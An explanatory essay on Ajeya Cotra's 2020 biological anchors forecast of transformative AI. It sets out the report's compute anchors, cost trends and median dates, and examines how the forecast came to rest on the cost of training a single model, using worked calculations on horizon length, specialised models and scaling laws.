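# The "transformative model" in the 2020 biological anchors report: how a forecast of transformative AI became a forecast about one trained model

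## What does the 2020 report forecast, and how does it reach a date?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a four-part draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra wrote it between about May 2019 and July 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds, among other things, work on the risks of advanced AI. Transformative AI means software, whether one program or many, that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra expressed this as the world economy doubling every two and a half years, instead of roughly every 25 as it does now. To estimate when this would happen, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI model, using the human brain and its evolution as guides, and then asked when someone could afford it.

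Cotra announced the draft on September 18, 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, and asked for comments. The draft is labeled "work in progress" and states that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Cotra warned that it might well contain errors and asked readers not to share its graphs on social media. It never became an official publication. It runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices and comes with a working Python model in which readers can enter their own numbers.

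In Daniel Filan's 2021 interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said Open Philanthropy wanted to know from the forecast whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was a real possibility, with a probability in the tens of percent. If it was, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and make more specific bets, since it could probably already name the institutions and techniques that would matter. If there was no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive in the next 30 years, slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, would look better. The somewhat arbitrary year 2036 in the results comes from her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%.

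Cotra told Filan that earlier forecasters, in a tradition going back to Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, had estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in chip prices, and expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. A computer that could run the brain's program is of little use without that program, and Cotra thought the method left out the large cost of finding it. Most of her report estimates that cost.

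### Parameters, training and FLOP

Developers of modern AI find the program by training a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start at random values. During training, software feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its output on similar examples. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, describes a network that learns to tell dogs from cats after a million labelled photographs, without anyone writing down how the two differ. The whole process, from random numbers to finished model, is called a training run.

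Its cost depends on how much arithmetic it takes. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP in it. (FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a machine or a brain.) A bigger model needs more arithmetic per example and more examples, so the total grows faster than the size of the model.

The yardstick for 2020 is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented that year. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cotra estimates that a person reading at normal speed would need about 3,000 years to read them. The training run took roughly 10²³ FLOP. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, took about as much computation and cost around $1 million.

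### How much computation would the training take?

The calculation has four steps. The first, which takes up most of the report, is to estimate how many FLOP a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain runs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He reasoned that the brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing does the work of about one FLOP. The uncertainty spans a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra then adjusted the figure for the difference between brains and software. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones; for example, a camera has fewer megapixels than an eye and takes more resources to make. But a transformative model would not need every ability a brain has. Weighing these considerations, she settled on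 a model that needs ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second, which for text means three or four words.

If such a model had proportions similar to those of 2020's neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra estimated how many training examples it would need from how data requirements had grown with the size of existing models.

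The remaining quantity was how long one example lasts, and Cotra was more uncertain about this than about anything else. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. For a skill such as mastering a new field of research, useful feedback might take months. Cotra called this duration the effective horizon length, defined as the subjective time a model must run, on average, before it gets one useful learning signal. Training compute increases in proportion to the horizon length, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore split the estimate into three "neural network" anchors, for short, medium and long horizons.

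Three further anchors borrow other quantities from biology:

- The lifetime anchor adds up what one brain computes between birth and the age of about 32, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, because trained models need far more experience than people do.
- The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and a long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.
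- The evolution anchor covers the computation in all the nervous systems among our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm, with some 10²¹ of them alive at any moment, and arrived at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The weights in the table are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor gives roughly the smallest amount of computation that would do.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
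|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
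| Evolution | All ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought there was about an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to give models feedback sooner, for instance by having people rate their intermediate steps. She doubted the lifetime anchor because of how existing systems had performed. GPT-3 had already taken in about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that consists of working with language. As for the possibility of needing more computation than evolution used, she pointed out that the entire AlphaStar training run amounts to less than a second of the computation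 in our ancestors' nervous systems.

She also set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, because if a training run of that size could produce a transformative model, some company would presumably have done it already. She partly reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

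The weights are judgements, and Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism she had received concerned them. As a check, she gave every anchor the same weight. The median and the chance of a date within 30 years hardly changed, though the chances for the first five or ten years changed a lot. Her estimate of the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which is the main reason the dates spread over so many decades.

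### When could someone pay for it?

The other three steps are trends, and Cotra spent much less time on them. Rohin Shah set out the figures in the Alignment Newsletter in October 2020.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the FLOP needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for a transformative model, because researchers had been working directly towards the image benchmark but could not yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model. Her assumed rate turned out to be far too slow. She also assumed that the total reduction would level off at a factor of between 10 and 100,000, depending on the anchor.

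Cotra also assumed that hardware would get cheaper, with the price of computation halving every two and a half years and levelling off by 2100, after falling by a factor of about two million.

Cotra also expected the cost of the most expensive training run to rise, from a few million dollars in 2020 to about $1 billion by 2025. It would then double about every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, because the US government had been willing to spend on a comparable scale for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

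A simplified example shows how these estimates produce a date. The medium-horizon median is a run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which would have cost $300,000 trillion in 2020 at the report's figure of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Suppose the computation required and the price of hardware both halve every two and a half years. After 25 years each has fallen about a thousandfold, so a run with the same result costs around $300 billion, roughly what the spending trend allows by then. With these midpoints, and ignoring the limits on each trend, the run becomes affordable in the mid-2040s.

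The full model does this for the whole range of requirements. For each year, it uses a single figure for the largest affordable run. The probability that the needed run is affordable is the share of the distribution of possible requirements that falls below that figure. For the last row of the table, Cotra assumed that no transformative AI would arrive this century, so the curve cannot reach 90% by 2100.

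### The dates

In a 2022 overview, the research group Epoch AI put the model's output at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median, the year by which the probability reaches one half, is 2052. Cotra rounded it to 2050. According to Shah, she guessed that factors outside the model roughly cancel at the median. A shortage of suitable training data or a halt in research would point to a later date, for example, and a cheaper way of building transformative AI to an earlier one. Epoch AI adds that a round number avoids a false impression of precision.

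Other accounts of the forecast differ by only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives 2053, and Karnofsky wrote of a roughly 50% chance by 2055. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave the report's results as a median of about 2050 and a probability of roughly 15% by 2036. The 15% figure answered Open Philanthropy's original question and was somewhat above the 10% that Karnofsky had proposed in 2016.

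Cotra regarded medians from 2040 to 2080 as defensible. Shah put his own assumptions into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2055, after dropping the genome anchor, giving more weight to shorter horizons and assuming companies would spend less. Cotra was more confident in the median than in either end of the curve. She thought the model overstates the chances of transformative AI in the next few years, when there is little time to overcome unexpected obstacles, and understates them for the distant future, when researchers will have had decades to find more efficient methods.

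All four steps concern one model. The anchors estimate how much computation is needed to train it, better algorithms reduce that amount, and the hardware and spending trends set the largest training run that one project could buy. The calculation therefore gives 2052 as the date by which there is an even chance that some project could afford to train a single transformative model, one whose copies would be enough to bring about the change. Cotra rounded that date and used it as her forecast for transformative AI.

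## How did "transformative AI" become "a transformative model"?

The term "transformative AI" is four years older than the report. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and needed a name for the kind of AI it had in mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

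This left a lot to individual judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
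- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be broader than existing terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence means a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Transformative AI might meet neither definition. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up science as a whole by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. Another is AI that speeds up a few very important areas of science but is limited elsewhere. *The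 Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws a similar contrast, arguing that the older terms imply people should mostly worry about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

Karnofsky wrote that his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years depended on there being many possible paths to it, some of which would not require replicating most of what a human brain does. Open Philanthropy wanted Cotra's report partly as a check on that estimate, but the report works out the cost of a single path, using the human brain as a benchmark.

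### How big a change, and from how many programs?

In a later note, Open Philanthropy said that most people who came across the definition pictured something much too small. They had heard talk of AI starting a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a far smaller change. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history, which changed much more after the original Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

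Cotra's growth test quantifies this. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year, while one that doubles every two and a half years grows by about 32% a year. After 25 years, the first is twice as large, and the second has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times as large.

Cotra told Filan that this growth could come from "a software program or set of software programs", and that Open Philanthropy had left this open on purpose. It wanted to discuss what could be extremely good or extremely bad about AI without first settling whether the cause would be one unified program or something more spread out, like the many inventions of the Industrial Revolution. It also wanted to avoid arguments about whether a machine without feelings, or one that cannot love, would count.

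Filan objected that a definition based only on impact gives little information about what the software is or does. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, and said that when thinking about strategy, she and her colleagues often pictured something more specific: one deep learning model, or a cluster of models with roughly similar designs, that together automate enough tasks to speed up growth that much.

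### What the report estimates instead

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Part 1 of Cotra's report defines a transformative model as a single trained AI model that would change the course of the world in a way "at least as profound" as the Industrial Revolution if people ran enough copies of it. The required impact is as large as in the definition of transformative AI, but it has to come from copies of one model.

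Cotra explained the substitution to Filan in 2021. She estimates how much computation it would take to train "a single model" that would cause the transition if "many copies of it were deployed everywhere", and she uses the date when that computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She did not mean that the transition would definitely happen this way, but a single model was concrete enough for her to work out a median date.

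Cotra writes in the report that her model is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his response to a critique by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The model instead estimates the probability that some project could obtain the computation for the training run, assuming that algorithms, spending and prices continue on their ordinary course.

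Between the definition and the estimate, four things change:

| | Transformative AI, as defined | Transformative model, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | One or many | One trained model, in many copies |
| What it must do | Speed up growth about tenfold | Be able to do so if people used copies wherever they were useful |
| In which economy | That of the year it arrives | That of about 2020 |
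| What sets the date | Someone builds it and it has its effect | Some project can afford the training run |

### An ability instead of an effect

Two of the three descriptions of transformative AI that Karnofsky gave in 2016 already concern what AI systems *could* do. He pointed out that systems able to do research unaided might in practice still work alongside human scientists, because the two could be faster together.

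A forecaster who predicts when an ability will arrive does not have to predict how quickly companies will buy the software, which laws will restrict it or how long factories will take to reorganise around it. But the forecast then leaves out the delay between the ability and its effect, which could be long. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen, and that developments in AI could "lock in" a similar change decades before it is complete. An organisation that hopes to influence the outcome may well care more about the earlier date, even though nobody would see the economy double in two and a half years until later.

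A model with this ability must also need little enough computation to be used widely. The report's figures suggest that whoever could train such a model could also use it on a large scale, though using it everywhere would take more hardware. In the simplified example from the previous section, better algorithms reduce a medium-horizon training run from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by the mid-2040s. That much computation could run a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second for about 95 million subjective years. If the training took a year, the same machines could then run about 95 million copies at human speed. That equals a few percent of the world's workforce, before anyone builds more computers or finds a way to run the model with less computation.

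The growth test plays no part in the calculation, which bases the amount of computation on the brain and on evolution. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. If so, replacing the tenfold speed-up with a fivefold or twentyfold one might not have changed the forecast dates.

### The economy of 2020 instead of the economy of the day

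Cotra told Filan that a transformative model is one that, "if you dropped it into the world today", would make the economy double within a couple of years and keep accelerating.

Holding the economy at its 2020 state let Cotra estimate one set of requirements for a transformative model, then lower them over time as algorithms improved. The requirements for transforming the economy of 2045 would depend on how earlier AI systems had already changed it, so she would have needed to forecast AI progress for every year in between, which is much of what she was trying to produce.

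But new technology rarely arrives all at once in an economy that has had no time to adapt. For example, Cotra notes in a footnote in Part 3 of the report that technology has already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, without much long-term effect on the share of people who can find jobs, because new technology also creates new work. If modern farm machinery had suddenly appeared in 1500, it would have taken over most human labour almost immediately. Instead, the machines came gradually, people moved into other jobs, and the world economy never grew at anywhere near 32% a year.

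A transformative model would probably also follow a series of weaker ones. Those models might already have done much of what it could have added to the economy of 2020, so its arrival would bring a smaller jump. Together, they might also have already sped up growth tenfold, in which case transformative AI would have come before any transformative model. It is hard to say whether this moves the date earlier or later.

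### Affordable instead of built

Cotra asked only when the training run would become affordable because she could answer that by extending trends from long records of what computation costs and what companies spend on it. No comparable record exists for predicting when someone will build a new kind of machine.

Being able to pay for a training run is very different from having the trained model. In the simplified example, the run costs about $300 billion in the mid-2040s. The calculation uses the first year in which some project could spend that much, even if nobody has suitable training data by then or the only companies rich enough prefer to spend the money on something else.

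### One model instead of many

Several programs can together pass the growth test even if none is a transformative model. Suppose that developing a new technology takes ten stages of equal length: searching the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, writing software, analysing the data, designing a product, testing it, planning production and manufacturing it. Ten companies each train a program that can do only one of these stages, but does it ten times as fast as people do. Suppose also that the economy grows in proportion to the speed at which new technologies appear.

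With one program in use, one of the ten stages takes a tenth of its former time and the other nine take as long as before, so the whole process takes 91% of its former time. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Programs in use | Time to develop a technology, compared with before | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25 years |
| One | 91% | About 23 years |
| Nine | 19% | Just under 5 years |
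| Ten | 10% | 2.5 years |

The ten programs together pass the growth test, so they are transformative AI, but none of them is a transformative model. Even if a billion copies of the literature program cut the time for its stage to zero, the other nine stages would take as long as before, and the economy would still need 22.5 years to double. In Cotra's calculation, transformative AI would not arrive in such a world until some project could afford to train a single model with enough of these abilities.

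Real research does not divide into ten equal stages, and growth depends on more than new technology. But whenever work has to pass through several stages, the slow ones hold back the whole process, so a set of programs can achieve far more than any one alone. The programs in the example would also have to be much better than the narrow systems that Cotra thought were within reach. In Part 3, she lists jobs that models trained on quick feedback could probably do largely or entirely by themselves, including customer service, research assistance and repetitive handwork in factories. She thought it likely that such models, trained with methods close to those of 2020, could automate more than 5% of all economically valuable work or make it much more efficient, but that would fall far short of a tenfold speed-up.

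Giving the ten programs a shared interface would not make them a transformative model, because the definition applies to trained models, not products. The case is harder if all ten start from the same model. For automated customer service, Cotra suggested training a general language model on text from the internet, then training it further on transcripts of real calls. If ten companies each adapted the same general model this way, one could describe the result as ten models or as ten versions of one.

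### The virtual worker and the brain

As a more concrete example of what a single transformative model might be, Cotra asked Filan to imagine a virtual human who could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She and her colleagues believed that such a model would be transformative if someone trained it today, though she called it "sufficient if not quite necessary".

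She did not expect anyone to build exactly this. A real transformative model could be better than people at some things, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable than a person overall. It would not have to be full AGI. But she thought that a model far less capable than a human in many respects would not be transformative if someone trained it today. This is narrower than Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few areas of science while being limited in others. The virtual worker brought back some of the generality that he had deliberately left out.

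A virtual worker might not be sufficient. A remote worker cannot carry out experiments by hand or assemble products in a factory. If those two of the ten stages continue at human speed, the process takes at least 20% as long as before, however fast the other eight become, and the economy doubles every five years at best. To pass the growth test in this example, virtual workers would also have to speed up the physical work, perhaps by designing better robots or by directing the people who do it. They may well do so, since a person can design machines remotely.

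The virtual worker also makes the comparison with a brain reasonable, because a human who works remotely does the job with one brain. Many copies of a model with the same abilities might be enough to transform the economy, and the brain shows that roughly a brain's worth of computation can be enough to run each copy, provided that someone finds the right program. Epoch AI describes the brain's role in the report as a "proof of concept".

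Cotra's step from the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to the model's 10¹⁶ relies on the same picture. She divided by about ten because the model could fall somewhat short of a virtual human, and multiplied by about a hundred because human designs are inefficient.

Karnofsky had been sceptical of brain comparisons in 2016. The most relevant trend he knew of was progress towards affordable computers as powerful as a brain, and he thought that, for many reasons, it had very limited relevance to forecasting what AI would be able to do. Cotra's use of the brain is more modest, because she estimates the computation needed for training separately for the anchors she weighted most heavily.

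The comparison with the human brain would not work for the ten specialised programs. A person who searches the literature uses the same brain to cook dinner and recognise friends, and nobody knows how much of the brain's computation the search alone requires. Cotra would have needed a separate estimate of the computation for each program, with no comparable brain to base it on.

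## Why does the calculation need one model trained in one run?

Cotra's formula for the cost of training describes a single neural network learning a single task. Cotra gives it in Part 3:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

She used it for the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor, which she gave a combined weight of 75%. The totals for the lifetime and evolution anchors come directly from biology and don't depend on the model's size, but she still compared them with the budget for one run.

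| Term | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | 1, in the simplest case |
| P | Number of parameters in the model | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| K and α | Constants that turn the number of parameters into the number of data points needed | 1,700 and 0.8 |

A data point here is one piece of useful feedback. The model needs K × Pᵅ of them, each takes H subjective seconds to produce, and each subjective second takes F FLOP.

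F is ten times the estimate for the brain, and P is calculated from F. In a typical network, each parameter performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per input. Cotra expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30. Dividing F, which is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, by 30 gives a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

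K and α come from Part 2 of the report. Theory suggested that α should be 1, while the measurements Cotra drew on ranged from 0.37 to 1.39. Part 3 uses her estimates of 1,700 and 0.8 in a smaller example, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, which gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. (The formula as printed has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, but her result is the one for 3 billion.)

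For the transformative model, raising the parameter count of 3 × 10¹⁴ to the power of 0.8 gives about 3.8 × 10¹¹. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter. If each data point lasts one second, training takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is close to 10³¹.

### Why a collection of models does not fit

Cotra defines F as "the model's FLOP / subj sec", H as the model's horizon length and P as the model's parameter count, in a passage that a commenter quotes under the Effective Altruism Forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. Each model has its own values for these quantities, so a group of different models has no single F, H or P.

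Adding the values for several models does not help. If ten models have 3 × 10¹³ parameters each, their total is 3 × 10¹⁴, but entering that total gives the training compute for one network ten times as large as each. The horizons cannot be added either, since a customer service program might get feedback within minutes and a research program only after months. K and α describe how much data one network needs as it grows, not how several networks would divide up a job.

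Cotra could have applied the formula to each model separately and added up the results, but only after deciding how many models there are, how large each is and what each learns.

The calculation allows for many copies of one model, even during training. Cotra describes a possible training run in which several copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds. The copies share the same parameters, so P is still the size of one model.

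### Effective horizon length

Training compute is proportional to H, so a model that waits a year for each piece of feedback needs about 30 million times as much compute to train as one that waits a second.

A long horizon differs from noisy feedback, although both increase the computation needed for learning. Cotra gave Filan the example of an image classifier that receives feedback on only half its answers. It needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. On a long-horizon task, a model has to take many steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and it can't take those steps in parallel. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons were already growing. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 had horizons of roughly 7 seconds, while those that played StarCraft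 and Dota in 2020 had horizons of 5 to 10 minutes.

The table shows what the formula gives at the midpoint of each of her three ranges, with the other terms at their central values.

| Anchor | Midpoint of H | Result of the formula (FLOP) | Median in Part 3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

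Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying midpoints, and her medians are 2 to 20 times lower. Epoch AI gives slightly different medians of 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷. These differences are small compared with the effect of the horizon.

The case for a long horizon depends partly on choosing a single model. Cotra thought that for one model to transform the economy "on its own", it would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It would have to replace workers in almost any job, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering with very little human help. Either way, it would keep meeting things that were not in its training data.

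Existing training methods are far less efficient than human learning. AlphaStar played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while a human professional trains for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, so she expected them to use ordinary training to find a model that is itself a fast learner, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution probably did something similar by selecting animals that learned well, with each generation lasting months or years. It might therefore take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

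A program with one fixed job might not need the ability to master a new profession. Cotra points out that law, medicine and consulting partly consist of separate episodes in which someone looks at a new problem and gives advice within hours or days. A model could learn to handle such episodes without that ability.

She also saw ways to shorten the horizon for a single model. The model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn a rule on short problems that also works on long ones, as with arithmetic. Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota program played games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

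A transformative model would probably learn some things from quick feedback and others from slow feedback, so H must be an average. A small share of slow feedback can account for most of that average. If 1% of data points take a year and the rest take a second, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra also tried a rule in which a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. She had no firm view on which pattern was right.

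Later experiments support treating the horizon as a multiplier. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, Jacob Hilton and colleagues found in 2023 that a longer horizon changes the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a post about the 2023 study, adds that the multiplier can vary a lot between tasks.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, concludes that the horizon of a real task is too hard to measure for precise forecasts, and that using the task's full horizon overestimates the compute needed for training. It takes months or years to see how a company does, but someone learning to run one gets much of the useful feedback far sooner. A developer can also train a model mostly on short tasks and only briefly on long ones. The researcher therefore leans towards shorter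 horizons, but keeps a broad range like Cotra's.

### What happens if ten models share the work?

The illustrative calculation below uses the formula to show roughly how much the choice of a single model matters. Cotra did not make this calculation.

Suppose n specialised models replace the transformative model, each with 1/n of its parameters and 1/n of its computation per subjective second, while K, α and H stay the same. Training each specialist then takes 1/nᵅ as many data points and 1/n as much computation per data point, so each training run uses 1/n¹⁺ᵅ as much computation. All n runs together use 1/nᵅ as much computation as the single run.

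With α at 0.8, training ten specialist models takes about a sixth of the computation needed to train the single model, and the largest run is 63 times smaller. With a hundred specialists, the total is 40 times smaller and the largest run about 4,000 times smaller. In the central case, the largest run falls from 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 10²⁹ with ten specialists and 1.6 × 10²⁷ with a hundred.

Splitting the work among smaller networks saves computation because a large network needs more data than a small one and has to process all of it with all of its parameters. The network that learns chemistry does not have to process the customer service examples.

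But this assumes that the work can be split into parts that require little of the same learning. A program that searches the literature and one that designs experiments both have to understand language, and both may need much of the same scientific knowledge. If nearly everything they have to learn is the same, each specialist has to be almost as large as the full model, and training ten of them takes almost ten times as much compute.

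The next table covers the cases in between for ten specialists. The second column shows how much of the full model would have to be knowledge that every specialist needs, if they divide the rest equally.

| Size of each specialist, compared with the full model | Share of the full model that all ten need | Largest run, compared with the full model's | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.6% | 16% |
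| 28% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| 55% | 50% | 34% | 340% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,000% |

The break-even size is about 28% of the full model. If the specialists have to be larger than this, training all ten takes more computation than training one model that does everything. They have to be larger once more than about a fifth of the full model is knowledge that all ten jobs need, which does not seem like much for jobs that all depend on language and reasoning. A company that wanted all ten abilities would then do better to train one general model.

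But if a different company pays for each specialist, the size of the largest run matters more than the total. If each specialist is 55% of the full size, the ten together cost more than three times as much as the single model, but each company pays about a third of the single model's price. The specialists could then become affordable before the single model.

Unequal horizons can reduce this advantage. Suppose one of the ten specialists must wait a year for feedback, the other nine get it within seconds, and a tenth of the single model's data points would last a year. If each specialist is a tenth of the single model's size, the largest run is only about six times smaller than the single model's, instead of 63 times, because one specialist has to do all the slow learning.

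### Does the exponent still hold?

The saving from specialisation depends on α, and the evidence on α has changed since 2020. In the standard study at the time, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computation to make their models 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data, which corresponds to an α of about a third.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and found that training data should grow about as fast as model size. Their three methods of estimating this imply that data should grow as model size raised to a power between 1.0 and 1.2. To test the finding, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger and used the same amount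 of computation.

Cotra's exponent of 0.8 was therefore much closer to the new result than to Kaplan's. If one token counts as one data point, her formula gives about 12 data points per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, while the developers used 20. But because her exponent is below 1, this ratio falls as models grow, to about two for the transformative model. Keeping it at 20 would take 6 × 10¹⁵ data points and, with a one-second horizon, 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is about nine times the central case, a modest change in an estimate that spans 22 orders of magnitude.

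In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found an error in Hoffmann's third method. After they corrected it, all three methods agreed that parameters and training tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also describes the best ratio of tokens to parameters as nearly constant. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives equal growth from theory and checks it against two sets of training runs.

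Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the question is still open. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual equation wrongly treats the effects of model size and data as independent, and they propose one in which the two interact. At the scale of the largest current models, the two equations give estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of 100. The new equation's estimates were closer where the researchers could check them against measurements.

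*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its results for two video games correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. This kind of training is closer to what Cotra had in mind for long horizons, but the largest run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers doubt that every such task follows a scaling law.

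The table repeats the calculation for ten specialists with each exponent.

| Source of the exponent | α | Total falls by a factor of | Largest run falls by a factor of | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0.8 | 6.3 | 63 | 28% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | About 1 | 10 | 100 | 32% |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 1.3 | 20 | 200 | 37% |

A higher exponent makes specialisation more attractive, but the break-even size stays between about a quarter and two fifths. The amount of learning the specialists have in common therefore matters more than the exact exponent.

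### What does the cost of one run leave out?

Counting a single run reflects how developers work. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can usually train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its settings in advance, using experiments with smaller models. The formula covers the large run but not the experiments or any earlier failed attempts.

Cotra allowed for these costs elsewhere. She estimated that a whole project in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and expected that ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. She capped spending on the final run at 1% of GDP, assuming that a project could spend that much each year for five years and that a fifth of the total would go to the final run.

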